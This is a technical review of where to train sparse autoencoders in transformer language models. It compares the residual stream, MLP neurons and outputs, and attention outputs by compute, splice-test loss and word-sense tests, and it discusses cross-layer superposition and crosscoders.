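The width argument favors the residual stream over MLP neurons but not over the MLP output, which is exactly as wide as the stream. In Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder with 16,384 latents has about 75 million parameters on the residual stream or the MLP output, and about 302 million on the MLP neurons.

Later collections support this. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of the same sizes on MLP outputs and on the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the same for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They still describe training as "computationally expensive", and for Qwen3-8B, the largest of their three models, they trained only on the stream in layers 0 to 8.

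A team that wanted to study MLPs with less compute could therefore have trained on MLP outputs instead of neurons and saved as much as by moving to the residual stream. Either move loses the link to individual neurons. Training compute rules out MLP neurons, the site of the 2023 study, but doesn't favor the residual stream over MLP outputs.

Training on the residual stream may also reduce the number of dictionaries needed. One dictionary halfway through Gemma 2 2B covers the accumulated outputs of layers that would otherwise need 26 dictionaries. This could reduce training compute by much more than a factor of four, but only if one dictionary of ordinary size can replace all 26. The potential reduction is probably part of the appeal of a single stream dictionary, although Templeton and colleagues do not mention it.

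### Whether the stream needs a larger dictionary

The residual stream collects the output of many layers, so it may well contain more features than the activations of one MLP. If so, a dictionary on the stream needs more latents, which offsets the compute saved by the stream's smaller width. Training compute scales with $nM$, so when the MLP is four times as wide as the stream, the stream dictionary takes less compute as long as it needs fewer than four times as many latents and trains on the same number of tokens.

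The most direct evidence comes from the April 2024 runs by Anthropic on MLP activations and the residual stream of a four-layer model, all with the same number of latents and steps. The fair comparison is between runs of similar sparsity, which used different penalty strengths:

| Site | Penalty strength | Active latents per token | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 10 | 26 | 0.185 |
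| Residual stream | 5 | 33 | 0.163 |
| MLP | 5 | 70 | 0.125 |
| Residual stream | 2 | 82 | 0.095 |

The stream runs have slightly more active latents, which accounts for some of their advantage. Interpolating between the MLP runs to match the stream's sparsity gives MLP errors of about 0.171 and 0.119, still above the stream's 0.163 and 0.095. On this measure, the stream did not need a larger dictionary. The model is tiny, though, and its stream had passed through only three layers. Conerly and colleagues also warned that the number of active latents can be unstable. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many latents changed the error by less than 1% but the number of active latents by 30%.

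Results from larger models are mixed. Lieberum and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the share of variance left unexplained was roughly comparable across their three sites at equal dictionary size. Their MLP site was the output, so this does not test the neurons. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the error on the stream rose with depth until the final layer, where it dropped. The error on the vectors that individual layers add to the stream peaked around layer 6 of 12. The rising error on the stream is what one would expect if features accumulate there, but it could have other causes.

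They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error with the same number of active latents. A dictionary large enough for the residual stream of a small model may therefore be much too small for a model like Sonnet. None of these studies compared how many latents the MLP neurons and the residual stream of a large model need. The available results don't suggest that the stream needs four times as many, but a shortage of latents would be hard to detect in the settings they come from.

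### Four against thirty-two

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Sonnet, the largest with 32 times as many latents as the smallest, so they could also have accepted a fourfold increase in compute to train on a wider input. If Sonnet's MLP is four times as wide as its residual stream, the usual ratio, training the 4-million-latent dictionary on neurons would have taken about as much compute per step as training one with 17 million latents on the stream, half the size of their largest. Training the largest on neurons would have taken as much as training one with 134 million latents on the stream. Compute would have limited the size of a study of MLP neurons in Sonnet, but would not have prevented one.

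The fitted law that Gao and colleagues published for GPT-4 makes it possible to estimate what the saving is worth. With 32 active latents per token, and after training to convergence, the normalised error is approximately

$$L(M) \approx 0.20 + 1.49\,M^{-0.163}$$

By this formula, a dictionary with about a million latents ($2^{20}$) has an error of 0.356. Since compute grows as $M^{1.65}$, four times the compute allows about 2.3 times as many latents, which reduces the error by about 6%, to 0.336. The constant term of 0.20 remains at any dictionary size. These figures come from a curve fitted to one model's stream, and they probably understate the benefit, because a larger dictionary also finds rarer concepts that contribute little to the average error.

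Width is only one of three factors in the formula, and other changes in training have had effects of the same order. About 65% of the latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary were dead, so nearly two-thirds of its compute was wasted, almost as much as the saving from width. Token budgets differ even more. Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for dictionaries of 32,000 to 524,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes dictionaries of up to 524,000 latents at the same site, trained on at most 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many. Token budgets alone do not show that the results are equally good.

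A factor of four matters more when a team trains many dictionaries. Gemma Scope contains more than 400, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity, and training them took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. One batch for a dictionary with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, so at the stated batch size of 4,096, a run of 8 billion tokens takes about a day. Increasing that to four days would be tolerable for one dictionary but a serious obstacle for thousands.

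### Sparse kernels and gated MLPs

The formula of $6nMT$ assumes that every latent takes part in every operation, although almost all latents are zero on any given token. Gao and colleagues wrote kernels, the low-level routines that carry out matrix operations on a GPU, to skip the zeros. With 32 active latents, the decoder needs to add up 32 columns of its matrix instead of 16 million. The same shortcut works for the gradients of the decoder, the latents and the encoder, and a rearrangement of the sum makes the gradient of the input bias cheap as well. Only the encoder's forward pass remains dense, because the autoencoder has to compute every latent before it can know which ones are active. In the limit of extreme sparsity, this reduces the compute sixfold:

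$$6nMT \;\rightarrow\; nMT$$

The remaining compute is still proportional to width, so sparse kernels reduce it at both sites and leave the ratio between them at four. The narrower residual stream may reduce memory by a smaller factor than compute. Gao and colleagues report that much of the memory goes to the encoder's outputs before TopK selects among them. The encoder produces one number per latent for every token in the batch, whatever the width of the site. With their batch of 131,072 tokens and a stream 2,500 wide, each latent has 131,072 of these numbers and 5,000 parameters. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces would reduce the first figure but make training somewhat slower.

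The ratio of four neurons per stream dimension is a convention from older MLPs, which have two weight matrices. Gated MLPs, the type in Gemma 2, have three, so keeping the same number of parameters means cutting the ratio to $4 \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, or about 2.7. If the ratio is $r$, using the stream saves a factor of $r$ with the same number of latents and $r^2$ with the same expansion factor. At 2.7 the savings are about 2.7 and 7, instead of 4 and 16. Gemma 2 2B is gated but keeps a ratio of 4, so the saving depends on the model.

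### Running a dictionary after training

Researchers also have to run a dictionary on each new text to find which latents are active. The encoder performs $nM$ multiplications per token, which for a large dictionary is comparable to running the language model. The decoder takes little compute at this stage, and many uses do not need it.

Gemma Scope's largest dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have about a million latents. On the residual stream, the encoder needs 2,304 × 1,048,576, or about 2.4 billion, multiplications per token, while the model's own blocks need about 2 billion. Computing every latent at one layer would therefore more than double the compute needed to run the model. The same dictionary on MLP neurons would need 9.7 billion multiplications. With 16,384 latents on the residual stream, the encoder adds less than 2% to the model's compute, and choosing between the stream and the neurons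 makes little difference.

Checking only a few known latents avoids most of this computation. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent depends on one row of the encoder, so checking it takes 2,304 multiplications on the stream and 9,216 on the neurons, both trivial. But a TopK latent also depends on how it ranks against all the others. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold could replace the ranking after training, with almost no loss if the training objective combined several values of $K$.

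For those who do need the whole dictionary, *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes a way to avoid computing every latent for each token. It divides the latents into groups, called experts, and a small router sends each activation vector to one of them. With a million latents in 64 groups, the encoder would compute about 16,000 latents per token instead of a million. The paper also examines the problem that different experts may learn copies of the same feature, which wastes part of the dictionary. It reports that the latents are as interpretable as those of TopK autoencoders.

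Some recent methods instead use more compute per token. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the single encoder pass with an iterative search for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation vector. The search takes about 69% of the time of a training step, and the method needs more compute than ordinary autoencoders in both training and use, but separate training runs find much more similar directions. Bricken and colleagues rejected iterative methods in 2023, partly because autoencoders scale more easily to very large datasets and partly because a strong search might recover features that the model itself cannot access. If such methods become common, the width of the site will matter more, because each round of the search typically compares the activation vector with the whole dictionary again.

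## The residual stream as the channel every layer shares

The residual stream and the MLP output have the same width, so width cannot explain a preference for the stream. One possible explanation is the transformer's architecture, in which an MLP output is just one contribution to the stream, and contributions reach later layers only through the stream.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has four steps.

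1. Every attention layer, every MLP and the final unembedding takes its input from the residual stream and from nowhere else.
2. The stream after block $L$, taken over all token positions, therefore fixes everything the model does afterwards.
3. An MLP layer has no such standing, because the block adds its output to a stream that also runs past it.
4. Because the stream is a running sum, one dictionary on it after block $L$ covers what all earlier layers have passed on, while a study of the MLPs needs a dictionary per layer and still misses attention.

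The first step holds by construction, and the second follows from it. For a text of $T$ tokens, the model's predictions $p$ are

$$p = F_L\big(x^{(L)}_1,\ x^{(L)}_2,\ \dots,\ x^{(L)}_T\big)$$

where $F_L$ stands for all the blocks after $L$ and the unembedding. The activations of blocks 1 to $L$ affect $p$ only through these $T$ vectors. In the language of probability, the stream screens off the earlier layers from the later ones: someone who knows it exactly cannot predict the output any better by also looking at earlier activations.

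In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream after the thirteenth layer is the sum of 27 vectors: the embedding, thirteen attention outputs and thirteen MLP outputs. Two texts can produce the same output from the thirteenth MLP but lead to different predictions, because the other 26 vectors may differ. Dictionaries on all thirteen MLPs would still leave out the embedding and the attention outputs.

Several works make parts of this argument. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) with the view that layers read from and write to a shared stream. Lieberum and colleagues state the second and third steps most plainly, in a footnote that calls the stream "the bottleneck by which the previous layers communicate with all later layers", but they use the point to explain a measurement rather than to choose where to train dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues do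 not list it among their reasons either, so the argument for training dictionaries on the residual stream is mostly implicit in this literature.

This argument is also limited, because its first two steps hold at every depth, including depth zero. The token embeddings at all positions determine everything the model does, as does the text itself, yet a dictionary trained on embeddings would reveal little about what the model infers from the text. The argument shows that the information is present somewhere in the stream, but not that a sparse dictionary can pick it out or that later layers use all of it. It is therefore a reason to prefer the stream to a single MLP at the same depth, but not to prefer the middle of the network to the beginning or the end.

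### The splice test

The second step concerns the exact stream, but a dictionary only approximates it. The splice test measures how much the approximation error affects the model's predictions. Researchers run the model up to the chosen site, replace the activations there with the dictionary's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers as usual. They then compare the cross-entropy loss with that of the unmodified model. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lieberum and colleagues call the increase in loss the delta LM loss.

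*Gemma Scope* reports how much a model's loss rises when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations, measured on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, dictionaries for the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than dictionaries for MLP or attention outputs with similar numbers of active latents, even though they left similar shares of the variance unexplained. The paper shows these results as curves, but the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring dictionaries, has exact figures for the residual stream after the thirteenth block. The dictionary there has 16,384 latents, of which about 80 are active on an average token, and explains 75% of the variance. Using its reconstruction raises the model's loss from 2.94 to 3.05.

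Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that the sites differ because a single layer typically contributes only a small fraction of the stream. Suppose the stream has length 100 at some token and one MLP contributes a vector of length 10. If a dictionary leaves 25% of the squared length unexplained, its error is half as long as the vector it reconstructs. The error is then 50 for the stream and 5 for the MLP output. The rest of the stream bypasses the MLP unchanged, so with the MLP dictionary, later layers read a stream that is off by 5% instead of 50%.

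The same asymmetry appears when a site's activations are removed entirely. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports figures for MLP dictionaries on another model, and the table lists those for that model's layer 16 beside those for the Gemma dictionary. Because the models differ, only comparisons within each column are meaningful.

| | Residual stream, Gemma 2 2B | One MLP, another model |
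|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token | 80 | 29 |
| Loss of the unmodified model | 2.94 | 1.970 |
| Loss with the dictionary spliced in | 3.05 | 1.981 |
| Loss with the site removed | 12.44 | 2.010 |
| Increase caused by the dictionary | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Share of loss recovered | 99% | 73% |

Removing one MLP adds only 0.04 to the loss. Removing the stream makes the model's predictions about as bad as a uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Such a guess would have a loss of 12.45, almost exactly the figure in the table.

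The last row shows a second way to report the splice test. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, define the loss recovered as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{dictionary}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{model}}}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the site's activations. A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that always returns zero scores 0%. In the table, the stream dictionary does ten times as much damage as the MLP dictionary but has a much better score, because its denominator is 9.5 instead of 0.04. The two versions of the test can therefore rank sites in opposite orders. Neither is a clean measure of dictionary quality across sites, since both depend on how much the model relies on the site.

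The ordering in Gemma does not hold in every model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found it again in the Gemma 3 models, where stream dictionaries had a higher loss but roughly comparable unexplained variance. But in Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that dictionaries on the stream and on MLP outputs tended to preserve the model's performance better than those on attention outputs. They suggest that attention outputs are more closely tied to interactions between words in context, while the stream and MLP outputs encode meaning more directly. By the bypass argument, dictionaries on attention outputs should do better than those on the stream, since an attention output is also just one term of the sum. Differences in how well each dictionary fits its site can evidently outweigh the bypass.

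Even within the residual stream, variance explained is a poor guide to how much a dictionary affects the model's loss. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* reports that its single dictionary for all layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 32 active latents, leaves 21% of the variance unexplained and raises the loss by 1.48. The single-layer dictionary on Neuronpedia leaves 25% unexplained and raises the loss by 0.11. The two evaluations differ in sparsity and in the layers they cover, so the thirteenfold gap in added loss is not a fair comparison of the designs, but it would not be visible from reconstruction error alone.

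Some researchers avoid the damage by putting the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) splices a dictionary into the stream after each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and writes the stream as

$$x = \mathrm{decode}(a) + e$$

where $a$ holds the latent activations and $e$ is whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. With $e$ held at its original value, the model's output doesn't change at all, and the researchers can alter individual latents to see what they do. This is useful for experiments, but it removes the splice test's warning. If $e$ contains something the model needs, the model still gets it, and no latent accounts for it.

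### A comparison based on word meanings

Ideally, a comparison of sites would not depend on how much the model relies on each one. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether latents distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of layer 4 of GPT-2 small, all with an expansion factor of 32 and the same penalty strength.

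Their test set has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it does not, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and "space" in a sentence about a gap between teeth. For each sentence, the researchers recorded which latent was most active on the word. Ideally, the top latent is the same when the meanings match and different when they don't. The results appear as four main scores:

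- Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top latent.
- Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that have the same meaning.
- F1 combines recall and precision.
- Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top latents.

The residual stream and MLP dictionaries had higher F1 scores than the attention dictionary, but the attention dictionary had markedly higher specificity. Minegishi and colleagues, who present this comparison in charts without exact values, conclude that attention helps the model tell meanings apart.

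That conclusion is plausible, since only attention can bring in the surrounding words, but a dictionary can look good on either score for trivial reasons. Minegishi and colleagues calculate that a dictionary whose top latent is random has a specificity of almost 1 and an F1 of almost 0. A dictionary whose top latent depends only on the word, whatever its meaning, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and therefore an F1 of 0.67. The stream includes the word's own embedding, so a latent that only identifies the word could easily be the most active one there, which would raise F1 without distinguishing the word's meanings.

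Their scores for publicly available dictionaries suggest that this is a real problem. A dictionary for GPT-2 small has a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.60, which gives an F1 of 0.73, not far above the word-only baseline. Its accuracy of 0.66 implies a specificity of about 0.38. Another, for Gemma 2 2B, has an F1 of 0.60, below that baseline, and an accuracy of 0.52, where guessing would give 0.50. The comparison of sites also used dictionaries trained by default on sentences from the same dataset as the test, and it covered one layer of one small model. It gives no reason to prefer the stream to the MLP output, though it suggests that attention outputs contain something that is less clear at the other two sites.

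### Why train on attention outputs

Dictionaries trained only on MLPs miss the movement of information between tokens. Kissane and colleagues trained dictionaries on attention outputs because attention layers had remained hard to interpret while work on MLPs and the residual stream advanced. Individual attention heads are no easier to interpret than individual neurons. The team used its dictionaries to estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles.

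The dictionaries covered all twelve layers of GPT-2 small. Between 3 and 21 latents were active on an average token, and the dictionaries recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss relative to zeroing the layer. The researchers inspected 30 randomly chosen latents from each layer by hand and judged about 80% of them interpretable. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that human judgment may be flawed.

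Many of the latents respond to repeated text. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", one latent in a two-layer model is active on the second "black" and promotes "board" as the next token. Researchers call this behaviour induction, and Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such latents, each for a different next token. They knew of none from MLP dictionaries and hypothesised that induction latents are unique to attention. A residual stream dictionary could in principle contain them too, since the attention layer adds its output to the stream.

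The exact site matters here. Kissane and colleagues concatenated the outputs of all heads before the attention layer's final matrix mixes them. They expected to find the same features on either side of this matrix, but before it, each latent's direction $d_i$ splits into one slice $d_{i,k}$ per head, and the lengths of the slices show how much each head contributes:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert_2}$$

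If one head's slice is nine times as long as each of three other heads' slices, and the remaining slices are zero, the first head's share is 9/12, or 75%. Training on all the heads together can also capture features that several heads produce jointly, which separate dictionaries for each head would split up.

The Gemma Scope results offer some evidence that attention and MLP outputs differ in kind. Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction error against token position in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error of attention dictionaries rose with position and was essentially flat after about 100 tokens, while the error of MLP dictionaries peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. The researchers speculate that attention does more when there is more preceding text, while MLPs do a lot of local work such as recognising short phrases. The error of stream dictionaries also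 rose with position but levelled off more gradually, as one would expect if the stream accumulates what attention brings in.

### Objections to the stream as a single site

The function $F_L$ needs the stream at all $T$ positions because later attention layers will bring information from other tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, Gemma 2 2B's stream at one depth consists of about 2.3 million numbers, of which a dictionary processes 2,304 at a time. In the "blackboard" example, before the relevant attention layer, the stream at the second "black" need not contain anything about "board", because that information is still at the earlier token. A researcher who looks only at the latents on this final token would conclude that the model has no prediction for the next token. The screening-off argument therefore holds only if the researcher examines the latents at every position, and even then the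 dictionary doesn't show which positions later layers will read.

The sum also hides which layer wrote a feature. This is less serious than it sounds, because the encoder reads the stream linearly. If $w$ is a latent's encoder row, then, up to constants,

$$w \cdot x^{(L)} = w \cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(w \cdot a^{(\ell)} + w \cdot m^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Anyone who saves each layer's output as the model runs can divide a latent's input among those outputs. A latent with an input of 6 might get 1 from the embedding, 4.5 from the MLP in block 7 and 0.5 from everything else. Kissane and colleagues use the same kind of decomposition to divide a latent's input among attention heads. The result shows which layers wrote along the latent's direction, but not the computation that led them to do so, and it can be hard to interpret if several layers write the feature jointly.

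A third difficulty is that a dictionary trained on the stream uses some of its capacity to represent information that is only passing through. A feature that block 2 writes and block 20 reads is present in the stream at every depth in between, so a dictionary trained at any of those depths may have a latent for it, even though the layers there don't use the feature. A dictionary trained on an MLP's output only has to represent what that MLP adds.

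The evidence on how much information the residual stream carries from layer to layer is mixed. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* found that the stream vectors at neighbouring layers are similar, more so in larger models, so the researchers expected latents to switch on at one layer and stay active afterwards. Individual latents were active at several layers over a sample of 10 million tokens. For any single token, though, a latent was usually active at only one layer, and the spread across layers was about a hundred times smaller than when all tokens were pooled. Learned transformations to align the layers' coordinates did not change this much. One explanation is that information changes direction as it moves through the network. Another is that the dictionary allows only 32 active latents per layer, so newly written features may crowd out older ones that are still in the stream.

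McDougall and colleagues ran into this duplication when they built dictionaries spanning several layers out of single-layer ones. Their first method selected latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept, so they had to start from the earliest layer and exclude later latents that closely matched ones already chosen. The duplication is a problem for anyone who trains a stream dictionary at every layer. It matters much less for a survey of concepts at a single depth, like the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, because a concept that the stream carries from block 2 to block 20 is still one of the model's concepts.

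### Why large collections cover all three sites

Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and sublayer because they consider a comprehensive set essential for circuit analysis. With autoencoders on the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, a researcher can separate what a layer brought in from other tokens, what it computed at the current token, and what was already in the stream.

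*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) went further for GPT-2 small. It trained dictionaries on all 12 attention outputs and at 24 points in the residual stream, one before each attention layer and each MLP. It also trained 12 dictionaries that each predict one MLP's output from its input. Each of the 48 dictionaries has 24,576 latents and took 20 hours to train on one GPU, for a total of 960 GPU-hours on a model with only 12 blocks.

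Researchers can also compare sites to see which one gives the simplest account of a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. It builds circuits from dictionary latents on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and compares them with circuits built from the individual coordinates of the same sites and from MLP neurons. The neuron circuits are competitive with those built from latents.

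Covering all three sites takes a lot of compute, and the collections cover the residual stream most fully. Lieberum and colleagues trained their dictionaries of about a million latents only on the residual stream, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the 27B model and the instruction-tuned 9B model, they trained only on the stream, again at three layers each. McDougall and colleagues likewise trained their million-latent single-layer dictionaries only on the stream, at four depths of each Gemma 3 model.

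## Cross-layer superposition: features written by several layers

Separate dictionaries for each layer describe a model clearly only if each feature comes from one layer. In cross-layer superposition, several layers produce a feature jointly, so it is spread over neurons in different layers rather than within one, as in ordinary superposition, and no single layer's output shows it cleanly. Templeton and colleagues gave this as one of two reasons for working on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet; the other was that it took less compute. If they are right, training on a single MLP cannot fully capture such features even with more compute, because part of each one lies outside that MLP.

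### Neighbouring layers as parallel branches

The idea sounds odd at first, since layers run one after another. But each layer only adds to the stream, so two consecutive MLPs (leaving out the attention layer between them) turn a stream vector $x$ into

$$x + \mathrm{MLP}_1(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_2\big(x + \mathrm{MLP}_1(x)\big)$$

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes such layers as "almost parallel branches". Both add their output to the same stream, and they differ from truly parallel branches only in that the later MLP also receives the earlier one's output.

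This difference disappears if the later MLP ignores the earlier one's output. Suppose the second MLP's input matrix maps everything the first writes to zero. Then $\mathrm{MLP}_2\big(x + \mathrm{MLP}_1(x)\big)$ equals $\mathrm{MLP}_2(x)$, and the result is

$$x + \mathrm{MLP}_1(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_2(x)$$

A single MLP containing the neurons of both layers would compute exactly this, so two MLPs in Gemma 2 2B would act as one layer of 18,432 neurons. Moving a neuron from one layer to the other, along with its weights, would change neither the model's predictions nor the size of its weights, so training does not favor keeping all of a feature's neurons in one layer. Four neurons can be divided between two layers in 16 ways, and only two of these put all four in the same layer. With four layers, only 4 of the 256 possible divisions do. Training may not produce all of these divisions equally often.

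In a trained model the condition can hold only approximately, and only for some neurons. When a computation takes several steps, a layer that combines two features has to come after the layers that produce them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore expect features to spread across layers when a model has more layers than its computation has steps. Templeton and colleagues suspect that cross-layer superposition begins in fairly small, shallow models and gets worse with scale. But spreading a feature has a drawback when many later layers use it, because layers that run before the feature is finished can only use what the residual stream already contains.

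### A feature that two layers write together

Let $a$ and $b$ be features that are each either 0 or 1, where $a$ means "this text is in Finnish" and $b$ means "this text is about sailing". Suppose the MLP in layer 1 adds $(a+b)/2$ along an initially empty direction of the residual stream, and the MLP in layer 2 adds $(a-b)/2$ along the same direction.

| $a$ | $b$ | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Stream between the layers | Stream after both |
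|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 1 writes 0.5 for both a Finnish text about cooking and an English text about sailing, so a dictionary trained on its output cannot separate them, however many latents it has. The dictionary's latent would respond to "Finnish or about sailing", which looks like a muddled concept. Layer 2's output is also ambiguous, since it is zero both when neither feature is present and when both are.

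After both layers, the stream along this direction equals $a$, so a dictionary trained there can find a clean latent for Finnish text without any information about how much each layer contributed. This is the argument for using the residual stream, but it holds only after every contributing layer has written to it. Between the two layers, the stream along this direction contains only what layer 1 wrote, so a dictionary trained there has the same problem as one trained on layer 1's output.

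A dictionary that reads both layer outputs together does even better, because adding the two outputs gives $a$ and subtracting the second from the first gives $b$, which is absent from the final stream along this direction.

The example concerns MLP outputs, and the result may differ for neurons. Suppose layer 1 has one neuron for Finnish and another for sailing, both writing along the same direction. A dictionary trained on the neurons can separate the two features, because they mix only when the output matrix adds them. If a single neuron responds to both, its activation is as ambiguous as the output. Training on another site instead of the neurons can therefore lose a distinction made within one layer, though the neurons alone would not show why the sailing neuron writes along a direction that ends up representing Finnish.

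### What the argument promises for the middle layer

Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are in cross-layer superposition. They argue that this is plausible, for much the same reasons as above, but do not measure how many features it affects. They say that a dictionary trained on the residual stream only partly solves the problem, because it cannot be used to interpret features that later layers help represent.

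How much this concession matters depends on how many layers it takes to write a feature. Suppose every feature in Gemma 2 2B takes the same number of consecutive blocks to write and is equally likely to start at any block that leaves room to finish. The table shows how many features have started but not finished at two depths. Block 13 is the middle of the model, and block 22 is close to the relative depth that OpenAI chose for GPT-4.

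| Blocks needed per feature | Unfinished after block 13 | Unfinished after block 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 3 | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| 10 | 9 of 13 (69%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

A dictionary trained on one MLP's output would miss part of every feature that takes more than one block to write. The middle of the residual stream is better in every row, but if features typically took ten blocks, most of those being written at that point would still be incomplete. Cross-layer superposition is therefore a reason to choose the stream over a single MLP, but by itself it favours a later layer over the middle. Anthropic must have had another reason for choosing the middle, and the one it gives in the paper is that it expected to find abstract features there.

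Cross-layer superposition also creates difficulties for ordinary transcoders, which predict the output of one MLP. If that output contains only a share of a feature, the transcoder has to learn a latent for that share. Templeton and colleagues describe transcoders as especially hard to reconcile with cross-layer superposition.

### One dictionary for all layers

Five months after the Sonnet paper, Lindsey and colleagues proposed a more direct solution, the crosscoder, in a note that they label preliminary. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary whose latents read from and write to the activations of several layers. With $x^{\ell}$ for the activations at layer $\ell$,

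$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\lVert x^{\ell} - \hat{x}^{\ell}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell}\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert_2$$

Each latent $i$ has a single activation $f_i$ per token but a separate decoder vector, $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$, at every layer $\ell$. The length of each vector measures how strongly the latent appears at that layer.

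In the Finnish example, the two stream positions hold $x^1 = (a+b)/2$ and $x^2 = a$. A crosscoder can recover both features with

$$f_a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x^2), \qquad f_b = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x^1 - x^2)$$

For an English text about sailing, $x^1$ is 0.5 and $x^2$ is 0, so $f_a$ is 0 and $f_b$ is 1. The latent for Finnish has length 0.5 at the first position and 1 at the second, while the latent for sailing has length 0.5 at the first and 0 at the second.

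The penalty uses the sum of the Finnish latent's lengths, 1.5. Two single-layer latents of lengths 0.5 and 1 that activated on the same tokens would incur the same penalty, so merging them helps a crosscoder only by freeing a latent for something else. Lindsey and colleagues chose this version partly to allow comparison with ordinary autoencoders. Treating all the directions as one long vector would instead give 1.12 and would favour latents that span many layers.

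Crosscoders also address a separate problem, persistence, in which a feature stays present across layers and the dictionary for each layer has to learn it again. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical five-layer example. Two features are present throughout, and two MLPs combine them into a third, which is present in the last three layers. Training an autoencoder on each layer would take 13 latents in total, compared with three for an ideal crosscoder.

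They tested the design on an 18-layer model, training one crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer and comparing it with 18 separate autoencoders. A crosscoder processes all 18 activation vectors for every latent, so at the same total number of latents it takes 18 times as much compute as the autoencoders. The results depend on which resource is held fixed:

- For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss.
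- For the same loss, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute at large budgets.
- At similar reconstruction error, the crosscoder described a token across the whole model with far fewer active latents, since it could count a persistent feature once, where the autoencoders might count it at every layer.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the crosscoder's lower loss at a given number of latents to redundant structure across layers. But features persist in the residual stream, which would produce such redundancy even if a single layer wrote each feature. The lower loss is therefore weak evidence that several layers write features together. Training a crosscoder on MLP outputs, which do not accumulate from layer to layer, would rule out persistence as the explanation.

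The team also tried to reduce compute by restricting each latent to a window of consecutive layers. The loss changed roughly linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no narrow window captured most of the benefit. This suggests that features have no typical span, so neither the three-block row nor the ten-block row above describes all of them. In another variant, each latent read from one layer and wrote to that layer and all later ones. This variant needed a dictionary 3 to 4 times larger to match the full crosscoder, but it was slightly more efficient in compute. Anthropic's later cross-layer transcoders have the same one-way structure.

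### Layer profiles and drifting directions

The length of a latent's direction at each layer shows how strong the latent is there. Lindsey and colleagues plotted these lengths for 50 randomly chosen latents. Most peaked at one layer and weakened before and after it. Sometimes the decline was sudden, which suggests a feature tied to a few layers, but often it was gradual, and many latents remained substantial across most or all of the model.

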